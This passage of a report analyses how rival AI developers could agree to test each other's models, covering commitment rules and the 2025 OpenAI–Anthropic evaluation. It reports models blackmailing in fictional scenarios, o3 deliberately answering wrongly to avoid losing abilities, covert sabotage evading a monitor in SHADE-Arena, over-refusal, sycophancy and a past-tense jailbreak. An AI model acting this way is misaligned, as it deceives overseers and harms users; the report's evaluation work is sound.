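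The delta assumption is also problematic because it requires three companies to regroup smoothly just after an agreement among them has failed. It also assumes that the leaver's next move won't affect their payoff. Suppose D uses its head start to take customers worth 3 from each of the others. If they continue testing, they get −1 each, so they stop, and D loses the 12 it expected. Fierce competition therefore makes a breakup more likely, whether or not anyone threatened one.

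Some older work in game theory assumes that the remaining players will do as much harm as they can to a player who leaves. This assumption makes almost any agreement look stable, but it implies that companies would seriously damage themselves to harm a rival.

Delta is the safer assumption for someone designing an agreement. If the agreement holds when the others would carry on without a developer that refuses or leaves, it will also hold when they would stop cooperating. An agreement that works only under the gamma assumption can fail because the remaining members reasonably carry on.

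### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Developers have written fallbacks into their safety policies. These fallbacks concern safeguards in general, not joint testing, but they show what companies will promise when they can't control their competitors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. According to The Decoder, a system with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, adding that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

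OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Under these conditions, the clause permits less than simply copying the least careful competitor. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's system is "high-risk" and whether its safeguards are "comparable", and the word "may" allows it to leave its requirements unchanged. The clause as announced also sets no condition for restoring the old requirements if the rival later improves.

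By June 2026, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets legal duties in California and the EU. It wrote there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, which suggests the clause still applied. Two months later, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, so the clause's wording may change.

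### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

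Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting a model from theft, is now an industry-wide recommendation, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

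Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
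- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

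Anthropic's two promises to delay leave a gap. Suppose that three competitors also have highly capable models, but only two of them have strong safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and one competitor is not careful. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing, so rivals cannot rely on it.

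Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in. Joint testing could supply some of that information, since a developer learns more about its rivals' safeguards by testing their models than by only reading their announcements. But the tests could also show that one rival's safeguards are weak, which would release Anthropic from a promise to delay.

### Does one defection lower everyone's standard?

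Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism, and GovAI described its initial reaction to Anthropic's rewrite as "rather negative". The central objection to such clauses is that one defection can lower everyone's standard. Suppose four developers have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and one of them releases a model with safeguards that score 3. If the other three relax theirs to 4, one point above the defector, those three can each claim to be more careful than the worst competitor, but the public has four weakly protected models instead of one.

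Anthropic worried that if other developers paused, the least careful one would determine how fast AI development proceeds. The critics worry that, without a pause, the least careful developer's safety practices will become the standard for all of them.

The harm from the relaxation depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one poorly guarded model, so once that model is available, a second may add little. But if models can cause accidents by themselves, each poorly guarded one adds to the risk. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident from four such models is about 18.5%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should account for this, provided that the company counts what its competitors will do under similar clauses and not just its own contribution.

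Anthropic's policy places a procedural check on this sort of reasoning. When the company justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models are already dangerous, it has to explain in a report what it knows about those competitors, how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. These requirements make it harder for the company to relax its standards quietly, but they don't stop several companies from approving the same argument one after another.

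Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason to expect standards to rise instead. He writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. In the four-developer example, this hiring advantage would be a private benefit that lowers the net cost of joining, and if it brought that cost below 4, the fallback would hardly matter. Amodei has a stake in this claim, though, and recruits may respond more to a visible practice than to an expensive one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading by example also draws its competitors into a faster race, and that Anthropic's standard is still far too low.

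Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely but, as thezvi points out, he does not explain how the company would find that out. Thezvi also wants him to say whether a pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. The answer matters to rivals because, without it, they can't tell what their own agreement to a pause would achieve. They know that Anthropic doesn't favour a pause while others continue, but not what it would do if they all agreed to one.

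Anthropic's recent conduct has been more cautious than its written promises seem to require. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei described the training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger. A company that drops a promise to pause may therefore still pause, but competitors can't plan around Anthropic's decision because it acted unilaterally and can reverse course without their agreement.

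Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether the written commitments apply. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. In a document dated the day before, the company said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, but that the filing does not identify the future models or give a date for them. Without those details, and without knowing how Anthropic ranks its competitors, outsiders cannot tell whether it has promised to delay.

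### A checklist for a sound fallback

1. Is the trigger defined? The agreement should name the event, the evidence that proves it and the people who decide. Members can easily see that a developer missed the agreed date for opening its model, or released it before the tests were finished. They will find it much harder to agree on whether an outsider's safeguards are "comparable". A developer that a court order or a security breach prevents from taking part needs different treatment from one that refuses.

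2. Does the harm fall on the developer that left? Members can stop testing its models, leave it out of joint results and keep routine findings to themselves. They should still warn it about faults that could hurt the public, and none of them should weaken its own safeguards in response. This limits how much they can withhold. If what remains leaves the outsider with more than 6, the agreement needs another source of pressure, such as customers who insist on tested models.

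3. Would the members carry it out? They can check by working out their payoffs after one departure, then after two. In the example, three members would rather carry on than stop, so a threat to stop needs a penalty behind it. Two would rather stop, so a promise to carry on would need support instead. The members should also check what happens if the leaver uses its freedom to take their customers.

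4. Can the developer come back, and at what price? If it can never return, it has no reason to change its mind. If returning is free, each developer can step out for an important launch and rejoin afterwards, gaining 6 each time the other three carry on. The price of returning therefore has to be more than 6 for each release it skipped. Part of that could be late testing of the models it released while it was outside, with the results going to every member.

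## Writing the rule that brings commitments into force

An opt-in rule applies before any fallback for a developer that refuses or leaves, when several developers are willing to test but none wants to open its model first. They could start in four ways. One developer can go first and invite the others to match it, or two can swap access. A larger group can agree that nobody has to test until enough of them have signed. Or each developer can state in advance how much testing it will do, depending on how much the others do.

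### Going first, or swapping access

In the four-developer example, a developer that opens its model alone gets −6. It may hope a rival will follow, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it pledged to match Anthropic's offer to host embedded evaluators (independent testers with nearly the same access as a company's own staff). But in the example, each rival still does better by staying out.

A conditional offer works better, but the developer making it gains only if it brings in at least two others. A swap between just two developers leaves each of them 2 worse off, unless they gain something from each other that outsiders don't share. Suppose each learns enough about its own model from the other's tests to cut its net cost from 10 to 7. Each then gains 1 from the swap. The swap is also fairly easy to enforce, because if one stops, the other would rather stop too. But the pair is unlikely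 to grow, because the two outsiders get 8 each, and one that joined on the same terms would get only 5.

### How many signatures to require

Under a threshold rule, signatures have no effect until enough developers have signed. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target. The threshold in the example should be at least three, because two members would each lose 2.

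Suppose each of the four developers signs with probability 0.9, because a board vote or a legal problem may stop even a willing company. All four then sign 66% of the time, and at least three sign 95% of the time. Full participation is worth 24 in total, so a threshold of four gives an expected total of about 15.7. With a threshold of three, there is also a 29% chance that exactly three sign and produce a total of 18, which raises the expected total to about 21.0.

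However, a lower threshold makes developers less willing to sign. With a threshold of four, a refusal leaves everyone with 0, so a willing developer loses nothing by signing. With a threshold of three, a developer that expects the others to sign gets 12 by staying out and 6 by joining. If D stays out on purpose and the other three each sign with probability 0.9, all three sign only 73% of the time, and the expected total is 13.1, less than with a threshold of four.

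The result is even worse if nobody knows who will stay out. With a threshold of three, a developer gains 2 by signing if exactly two others sign and loses 6 if all three do. The expected gain and loss are equal when each of the others signs with probability one half. If all four developers sign with that probability, the agreement takes effect only 31% of the time and the expected total is 6.

With a threshold of four, a developer that expects someone else to refuse has no reason to sign, so all four refusing is also a stable outcome. A sponsor could fix this by promising each signatory a payment of 1 if the agreement fails to take effect. Each developer would then do better by signing, whatever the others did, and the sponsor would pay nothing if all four signed.

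Renegotiation is harder to prevent. If D refuses, the other three can each gain 2 by signing a new agreement with a threshold of three. If D expects this, it refuses. The original agreement could bar its signatories from making a smaller deal before the next round of releases, but that would be as hard to defend as a penalty for testing after a departure.

Unanimity also becomes less likely as the group grows. If nine developers each independently sign with probability 0.9, all nine sign only 39% of the time, while at least seven sign 95% of the time. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, reviews earlier experiments on shared projects and reports that requiring unanimous approval seemed to lower contributions overall. He also points out that organisers who set a target too high lose contributions that could have paid for a smaller project.

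People sometimes join even when they would gain more by staying out. Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2024), in *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, ran an experiment with the same proportions as the four-developer example. Each unit that one of four people contributed returned 0.4 to all four. In each of 12 rounds, the 48 students decided in turn whether to join a partnership that shared its members' costs equally, knowing how many had already joined. They then chose how much to contribute. Selfish players would form a partnership of three. The first to decide would refuse, because the other three would then find it worthwhile to join.

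Participants chose to join 62% of the time when they were first, and 65% of the time when they were last and three others had already joined. When the last person could complete a group of three, participants joined only 64% of the time, even though joining would have earned them more. Partnerships formed in 75% of cases, with two members in 33%, three in 25% and four in 17%. None of the 576 sets of answers matched the selfish prediction exactly. A company with lawyers and a finance department may follow its financial interest more strictly than a student playing for a few euros, so the 65% probably overstates how often a fourth developer would join.

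### Letting each developer set its own condition

A single threshold treats all developers alike, but a cautious company may want more partners than a bold one. Suppose A will join if at least one other developer does, B if at least two others do and C if at least three others do, while D will never join. Without D, C can have at most two partners, so it drops out. B then has only A left and drops out too. That leaves A without a partner, so nobody joins, even though three of the four were willing to test.

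If D instead says it will join when all three others do, the conditions allow either all four to join or none. No smaller group works, because C and D each need everyone and B needs at least two partners. The agreement therefore has to specify which outcome applies, or each developer could wait for the others and claim to have kept its word.

It also matters whether a condition counts the party that sets it. Reischmann's participants could offer to contribute if at least *k* other people did, whereas offers in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) specify the total number of contributors. Suppose A, B and C ask for at least one, two and three members respectively, and D refuses to join. If each party counts itself, A, B and C all join. If each counts only other members, nobody joins, because C needs D,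 B needs C, and A needs B or C.

Under this mechanism, the largest group whose conditions all hold has to contribute. Reischmann tested it on 195 people, mainly students, in fixed groups of five over 20 rounds. Each person had 10 points per round to keep or put into a group project, and all five members received 6 points for every 10 contributed. In some groups, people simply chose whether to contribute or keep their points. In the others, each person chose a condition for contributing, from "in any case" to "in no case", and a computer worked out who had to contribute.

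Over the last ten rounds, people contributed 93% of the time with conditional offers and 60% without them. In a second version, each person had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody else knew who would get nothing. Among those who did benefit, the rates were 81% with conditional offers and 53% without. Contributions under conditional offers fell sharply at the end of this version, partly because some people tried to free-ride on groups that had already settled. When more than one person in a group stopped contributing, the whole group's contributions usually collapsed.

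This is good evidence that conditional offers can work, but the computer enforced every offer, so nobody could promise to contribute and then keep the points. Contribution rates were also similar in the early rounds, and most of the difference appeared after round ten. If each major model release counted as a round, a developer with four releases a year would take two and a half years to reach round ten.

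Reischmann and Oechssler also prove that if people choose offers that can't leave them worse off than they are now, every stable outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Only about half of the offers in Reischmann's experiment met this condition. Even so, 14 of the 20 groups using conditional offers settled on an outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient.

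Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, however. In the four-developer example, full participation meets it, but so does the outcome with three members and D outside, because D would lose 6 by joining. Conditional offers can keep a group from unravelling and still leave the last free-rider outside.

### Offers that depend on how much the others do

Developers can also vary how much testing they offer. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about cutting emissions. Country A passes a law offering to cut 1 gigatonne for every 2 cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a law offering to cut 8 gigatonnes if worldwide cuts reach 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 total 34, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. AI developers could make similar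 offers, measured in weeks of testing.

If D withdraws in this example, the other three can reach at most 26, so B and C owe nothing. A then has nobody left to match and owes nothing either. Matching offers without a minimum avoid that sudden drop, but they can hold every developer to the lowest limit any of them sets. This happens, for example, if each of four developers offers to do as much as the average of the other three, up to its own limit.

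A schedule with two steps can do better. Suppose costs and benefits are proportional to the amount of testing, so a developer that does 40% of the tests bears a cost of 4 and gives each developer a benefit of 1.6. Each developer promises full testing if all three others do the same, and 40% if only two others take part. If D refuses, the other three each get a net 0.8 and D gets 4.8. D would get a net 6 by joining, so it joins. Any reduced level below 50% would also make joining the better choice for D.

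| Opt-in rule | Expected total if each signs with probability 0.9 | If the other three sign, D gets by signing | If the other three sign, D gets by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests unless all four sign | 15.7 | 6 | 0 |
| Signatories test if at least three sign | 21.0 | 6 | 12 |
| Full testing with four, 40% with three | 17.8 | 6 | 4.8 |

After a refusal, the three would each gain 1.2 by going back to full testing, so the schedule still has to bind them. But this is less tempting than the 2 they could gain by abandoning a threshold of four, and they would be doing some testing in the meantime. The disadvantage is that if a genuine legal problem keeps D out, the others test less than they would like.

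*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) analyses such schedules in general, under the rule that the largest set of contributions consistent with every offer takes effect. If players can only withdraw one at a time, any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than without the scheme can be stable, including poor ones. If players can also change their offers in groups, the stable outcomes are those in the core, meaning outcomes that no group could improve on by acting alone. But in the four-developer example without payments between developers, the core also includes the outcome where three join and D stays out, because the three can't do better without D and D prefers to stay out.

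The simulations are encouraging, though they assume that everyone keeps their promises. In the 2025 paper, three countries started with no offers, and each year one revised its offer in response to the others'. In all but a few of 100 runs, the countries came close to the core within 30 years. Heitzig and colleagues used software agents that learned by trial and error. In a simple game, these agents did better with conditional offers than without them but did not find the strongest equilibria. The results from a fuller model of the climate and the economy were "mixed and somewhat inconclusive".

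If each developer can make only one offer, joint testing can get stuck at a low level. Suppose four developers each test one model a quarter on condition that the others do too, and all would prefer two. If one changes its offer to "two, if the others do two" and the others don't change theirs at the same time, the existing testing stops. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026), a draft marked "very preliminary", therefore lets each player make two offers, one that preserves the current arrangement and one that proposes something better.

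Oechssler also mentions a later experiment in which a version of the mechanism worked with groups of 15, more than the eight or nine developers that Musk had in mind. He describes a use outside the laboratory too, a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000. People promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised as much. Those donors lost nothing if a pledge failed, whereas an AI developer would have to hold staff and a launch date until it knew the result.

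### What makes a conditional promise binding

When two developers each promise to join if the other does, the promises are circular, and the developers would keep them whether both joined or both refused. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) devised a model of conditional commitments that avoids this circularity. They proved that with suitable commitments, two players can reach any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still choose to play the game without one.

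In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, joint testing gives each developer 2, and either can guarantee itself 0 by refusing. The theorem therefore covers joint testing, joint refusal and many lopsided deals. For example, both developers might open their models on four releases out of five and only A on the fifth. A would average 0.8 and B 2.8, and A would still accept if the alternative were no testing. The theorem shows which outcomes conditional promises could support, but not which one developers would choose. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), which is marked preliminary and incomplete, claims the stronger result that the right procedure for making commitments can always achieve Pareto efficiency.

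Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, in which the players' programs read each other before acting, gives a similar range of outcomes. But a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because an extra space in the other program's code would stop it from cooperating. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical logic to design programs that can cooperate even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with a program that defects. Programs can also simulate each other, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's result unless they share a source of random numbers.

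If company A promises to test only with rivals that have signed identical terms, a small edit by company B's lawyers could release A from its promise. A safer condition would specify what B must do, such as opening its model to testing by a certain date.

Developers also know things about their own models that their rivals do not. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theorem to players with private information, provided that none gains by misrepresenting what it knows. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds promises to reveal information if others do the same, and gives examples where these promises lead to efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure can't achieve. A developer might agree to list the known faults in its model only for rivals that had agreed to list theirs.

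All these results assume that players can bind themselves, and Xiong asks what would let them do so. Oechssler suggests contracts and refundable deposits. In the four-developer example, a member that leaves while the other three keep testing gets 12, compared with 6 if it stays. If each developer had paid a deposit of 7 that it would lose by not testing, leaving would give it only 5. Someone would still have to hold the deposits and decide whether each developer had tested.

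### A race in which developers may refuse to commit

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can choose whether to make a safety commitment. Two developers race for a prize of 10,000. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which costs 1, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The two also share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. A developer that takes precautions needs 100 rounds on average to finish, so the prize is worth about 100 per round and precautions hurt it mainly by slowing it down. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

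The model has three regions, depending on the risk of disaster. When the risk is below about 33%, two reckless developers earn more than two careful ones, because the gain in speed outweighs the risk. Between 33% and 78%, both would earn more if both were careful, but recklessness spreads. Above 78%, carefulness spreads without any agreement.

Han and colleagues then let the developers offer, before the race, to commit to safety. The commitment binds only if both offer it, and making a commitment lowers the developer's payoff in every round. The model has five strategies.

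| Strategy | Offers to commit? | If both commit | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed and careful | Yes | Careful | Reckless |
| Committed, careful and willing to punish | Yes | Careful, and punishes a cheat | Reckless |
| Cheat | Yes | Reckless | Reckless |
| Independent and careful | No | – | Careful |
| Openly reckless | No | – | Reckless |

In the version with peer sanctions, the honest developer punishes a cheat by cutting its speed by 1, but also slows itself down by either 0.3 or 1. In the institutional version, an outside body slows the cheat by 1 or 0.5 without slowing the honest developer. Nobody punishes a developer that refused to commit.

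*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, an earlier paper by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, suggests several such sanctions. Other developers might stop sharing knowledge with a developer that cheats, or damage its reputation so that it struggles to recruit. An institution might exclude it from a shared pool of AI research. The paper also mentions cyber-attacks, which no lawful testing agreement could include.

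Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more and occasionally try another at random. They calculated how much of the time each strategy prevailed. With peer sanctions, open recklessness dominated when the risk was low, committing and punishing dominated in the lower part of the middle region, and independent carefulness dominated at higher risks. Commitments helped most in the middle region when punishing others also set the punisher back heavily, because without commitments recklessness remained common there. However, this burden on punishers allowed some cheats to survive.

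The institutional version gave similar results, although the weaker penalty of 0.5 did less to promote safety in the middle region. Without voluntary commitments, both kinds of sanction applied to every reckless developer. When sanctions were strong and cheap to impose, they also made developers careful in the low-risk region, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Voluntary commitments are attractive because a regulator doesn't have to know the true risk. Developers in a low-risk race can decline to commit, and those in a riskier one have a reason to accept.

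"Over-regulation" is a questionable description, however, because the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses. A 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in the model because only the reckless developer loses anything. If a disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, recklessness would stop being worthwhile overall at a risk of about 17%, rather than 33%. Developers would still be free to refuse at risks between those two levels, and the model implies that they would.

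Voluntary commitments in the middle region also depend on each race having only two developers. If one developer wants an agreement and the other refuses, the first becomes reckless too, so the one that refused has no careful rival to overtake. Han and colleagues leave commitments among larger groups to future work. With four AI developers, the three willing ones can't easily punish D's refusal in this way, because D benefits from any testing they do.

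## Running the tests without giving away models or test questions

Once an agreement takes effect, each developer must let competitors test its model and run its own test questions on theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its in-house safety tests on four OpenAI models: the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. The companies exchanged results to catch misunderstandings, and both published on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's findings, and a parallel report (OpenAI,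 2025) presents OpenAI's.

All six models were already public, so this was not pre-deployment testing. Both companies have since replaced these models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. The results are therefore more useful for learning how rivals can test each other than for judging how safe current models are.

Each company reached the other's models through the public API and agreed to relax some of the safety filters outside the model. The tests therefore measured the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app. Anthropic left out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It also couldn't include o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's software didn't work with the API that o3-pro needed. OpenAI saw some of Claude's reasoning and published excerpts.

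Anthropic's largest test used an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. Starting from 250 short instructions, it invented situations and played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with bomb recipes, drug synthesis or attack planning, in most cases after a simple direct request. Opus 4 resisted more, and o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, from praising users excessively to encouraging their delusions. But o3 refused when it clearly shouldn't have in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

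In a fictional scenario where models could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with the other models'. Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful one that it must complete without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded at the hidden task much more often than OpenAI's, though Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own software, which handicapped OpenAI's models. Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned".

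OpenAI's tests fell into four groups.

| What OpenAI tested | How | Main result for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator over the user | Users tried to extract a secret password or talk the model out of its instructions | Perfect scores on the password test, level with o3, and slightly better than o3 when instructions conflicted |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Somewhat weaker than o3 and o4-mini, though grading errors explained most of the gap |
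| Avoiding false statements | Factual questions without web access | Few false answers, but refusals as high as 70% |
| Scheming | 13 simulated jobs that tempted the model to lie or cheat, 100 runs each | Almost no difference between the two companies |

OpenAI's models answered far more of the factual questions than Claude did, giving more right answers and more wrong ones. Rewording a question in the past tense worked best for getting Claude to answer what it was meant to refuse. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both answered a question about how people used to promote racism, although they were meant to refuse the same question about the present.

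Both companies warned against using the results for precise comparisons. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and wanted more standardized software next time. But Anthropic wrote that direct coordination takes a lot of logistical work and that it expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing. It preferred publishing test materials for anyone to use, which takes less work but lets every developer train on them.

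### What to settle before a rival gets access

Before testing an unreleased model, the developers must agree on several things that the 2025 exercise could leave open, including which version to test. Testing an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) leaves time to fix problems, but the model may change before launch. According to Anthropic's safety documentation, quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*, the testing organisation Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. A developer could also supply a version without trained refusals. A model that refuses questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them in detail, so testers need the unrestricted version to measure ability and the normal one to measure behaviour.

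Testers can find less when they have less time with a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Musk proposed a week or two, which is five to ten business days.

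Computers do much of the work quickly, so people are the bottleneck. Bowman and colleagues say a typical transcript from the automated auditor is about 6,000 words long. At that length, 1,250 conversations total 7.5 million words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 500 hours to read them. Anthropic relied partly on summaries written by Claude.

The developers also have to agree how deeply the tester may look into the model.

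| Access | What the tester can learn | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the model responds to requests | Answers that a rival could train on |
| Outputs and reasoning text | Whether the model planned a bad action or suspected a test | Its working, which teaches a rival more than answers alone |
| Internal workings | Whether activity inside the model fits what it writes | The model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or measurements taken from them |

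Seeing a model's reasoning can change how a tester interprets a result. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 believed that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, and its reasoning listed the questions it would get wrong on purpose. A tester who saw only the answers might have concluded that o3 lacked the knowledge. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret because it often avoided words associated with deception, even when the model was deceiving someone.

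Access to a model's internal workings is a much larger request. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that developers rarely share weights except with evaluators they have close relationships with. A competitor is therefore unlikely to get a copy. It could instead ask the developer to take specified measurements inside the model and return the readings, but it would have to trust the developer to take them properly.

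Testers should run at least some tests twice, once with the outside filters off to learn what happens if an attacker gets past them, and once with the filters on to learn what the public would encounter. Making conditions equal for both companies can also hide a product's protections. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away answers, GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75 out of 1 when its instructions came in a special developer message. OpenAI left that setting out of the main comparison because Claude had nothing equivalent, and GPT-4.1 scored lower in that comparison.

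The choice of test harness involves a similar trade-off. In 2025, each tester used its own harness, which kept the tests under its control but put the other company's models in an unfamiliar setting. The developer's harness would suit the model better, but the developer could then see and adjust the test. As a reasonable compromise, the tester could control the tasks and scoring while the developer supplies the part of the harness that formats tool requests as its model expects.

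Finally, the agreement should state who may repeat a test. Models do not answer the same way every time, so a model that attempts blackmail in 9 runs out of 100 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. A developer that disputes a result will want more runs, but it would need the questions to do them itself. An engineer from a third organisation could repeat the test without giving the developer the questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, considers it essential to repeat tests on later versions of a model, because this makes it possible to track abilities and safeguards over time.

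### How a test can leak

While checking whether a model is safe, the tester may also learn which tasks the model does unusually well, and it can save the model's answers for distillation. Musk expected logs to reveal any attempt to do this, but a thorough safety test, like distillation, requires thousands of varied prompts. A sudden run of ordinary programming tasks in a test about biological weapons would look suspicious, but the logs don't show what the tester later does with the answers.

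Test questions can also leak to the developer. A request sent through an ordinary API arrives on the developer's computers as readable text, and the developer may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they examined. They also cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which leaked questions inflated scores more in larger models.

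The danger with a safety test is that a model learns to behave well only on the test. Suppose a model helps with 40% of dangerous chemistry requests, and its developer trains it to refuse the 200 requests in a rival's test. The model will then pass that test, but it may still help with nearly 40% of other requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also warns that a developer could train a model to underperform on particular tests, which would hide a dangerous ability.

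Keeping test questions unpublished gives them some protection, but a developer can still receive them when its model is tested. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre and kept out of circulation so that models could not learn them. Scale has tested about 30 models on DualChem, and any tests run through a developer's ordinary API would have put the questions on that developer's computers.

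### Four defences and what each leaves exposed

The easiest defence is a contract that limits how each side may use the material it receives and how long it may keep that material. The tester promises not to train on the answers, the developer promises not to log the questions, and both delete their copies afterwards. An outside auditor can check the logging settings, but a mistake can still put the questions into a later training run without anyone noticing. If a rival's next model starts to resemble the tested one, the developer will find it hard to prove why.

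A neutral host could receive both the model and the questions and return only the results. Neither company would see the other's material, but the host would hold both, so one theft or careless employee could expose both. The host would also need enough computing power to run a leading model. A suitable host is hard to find because, as NPR reports, few people with the necessary skills are independent of AI companies.

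Sealed computing hardware removes the need for a host that can see everything. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts what it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read the data. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows.

1. One company rents the hardware and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
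2. The chip produces a signed record of the software running in the enclave, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Each company compares the record with the software it agreed to.
3. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each company reviews the other's code. It may hide commercially sensitive parts, provided that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
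5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever company they agreed should receive them.

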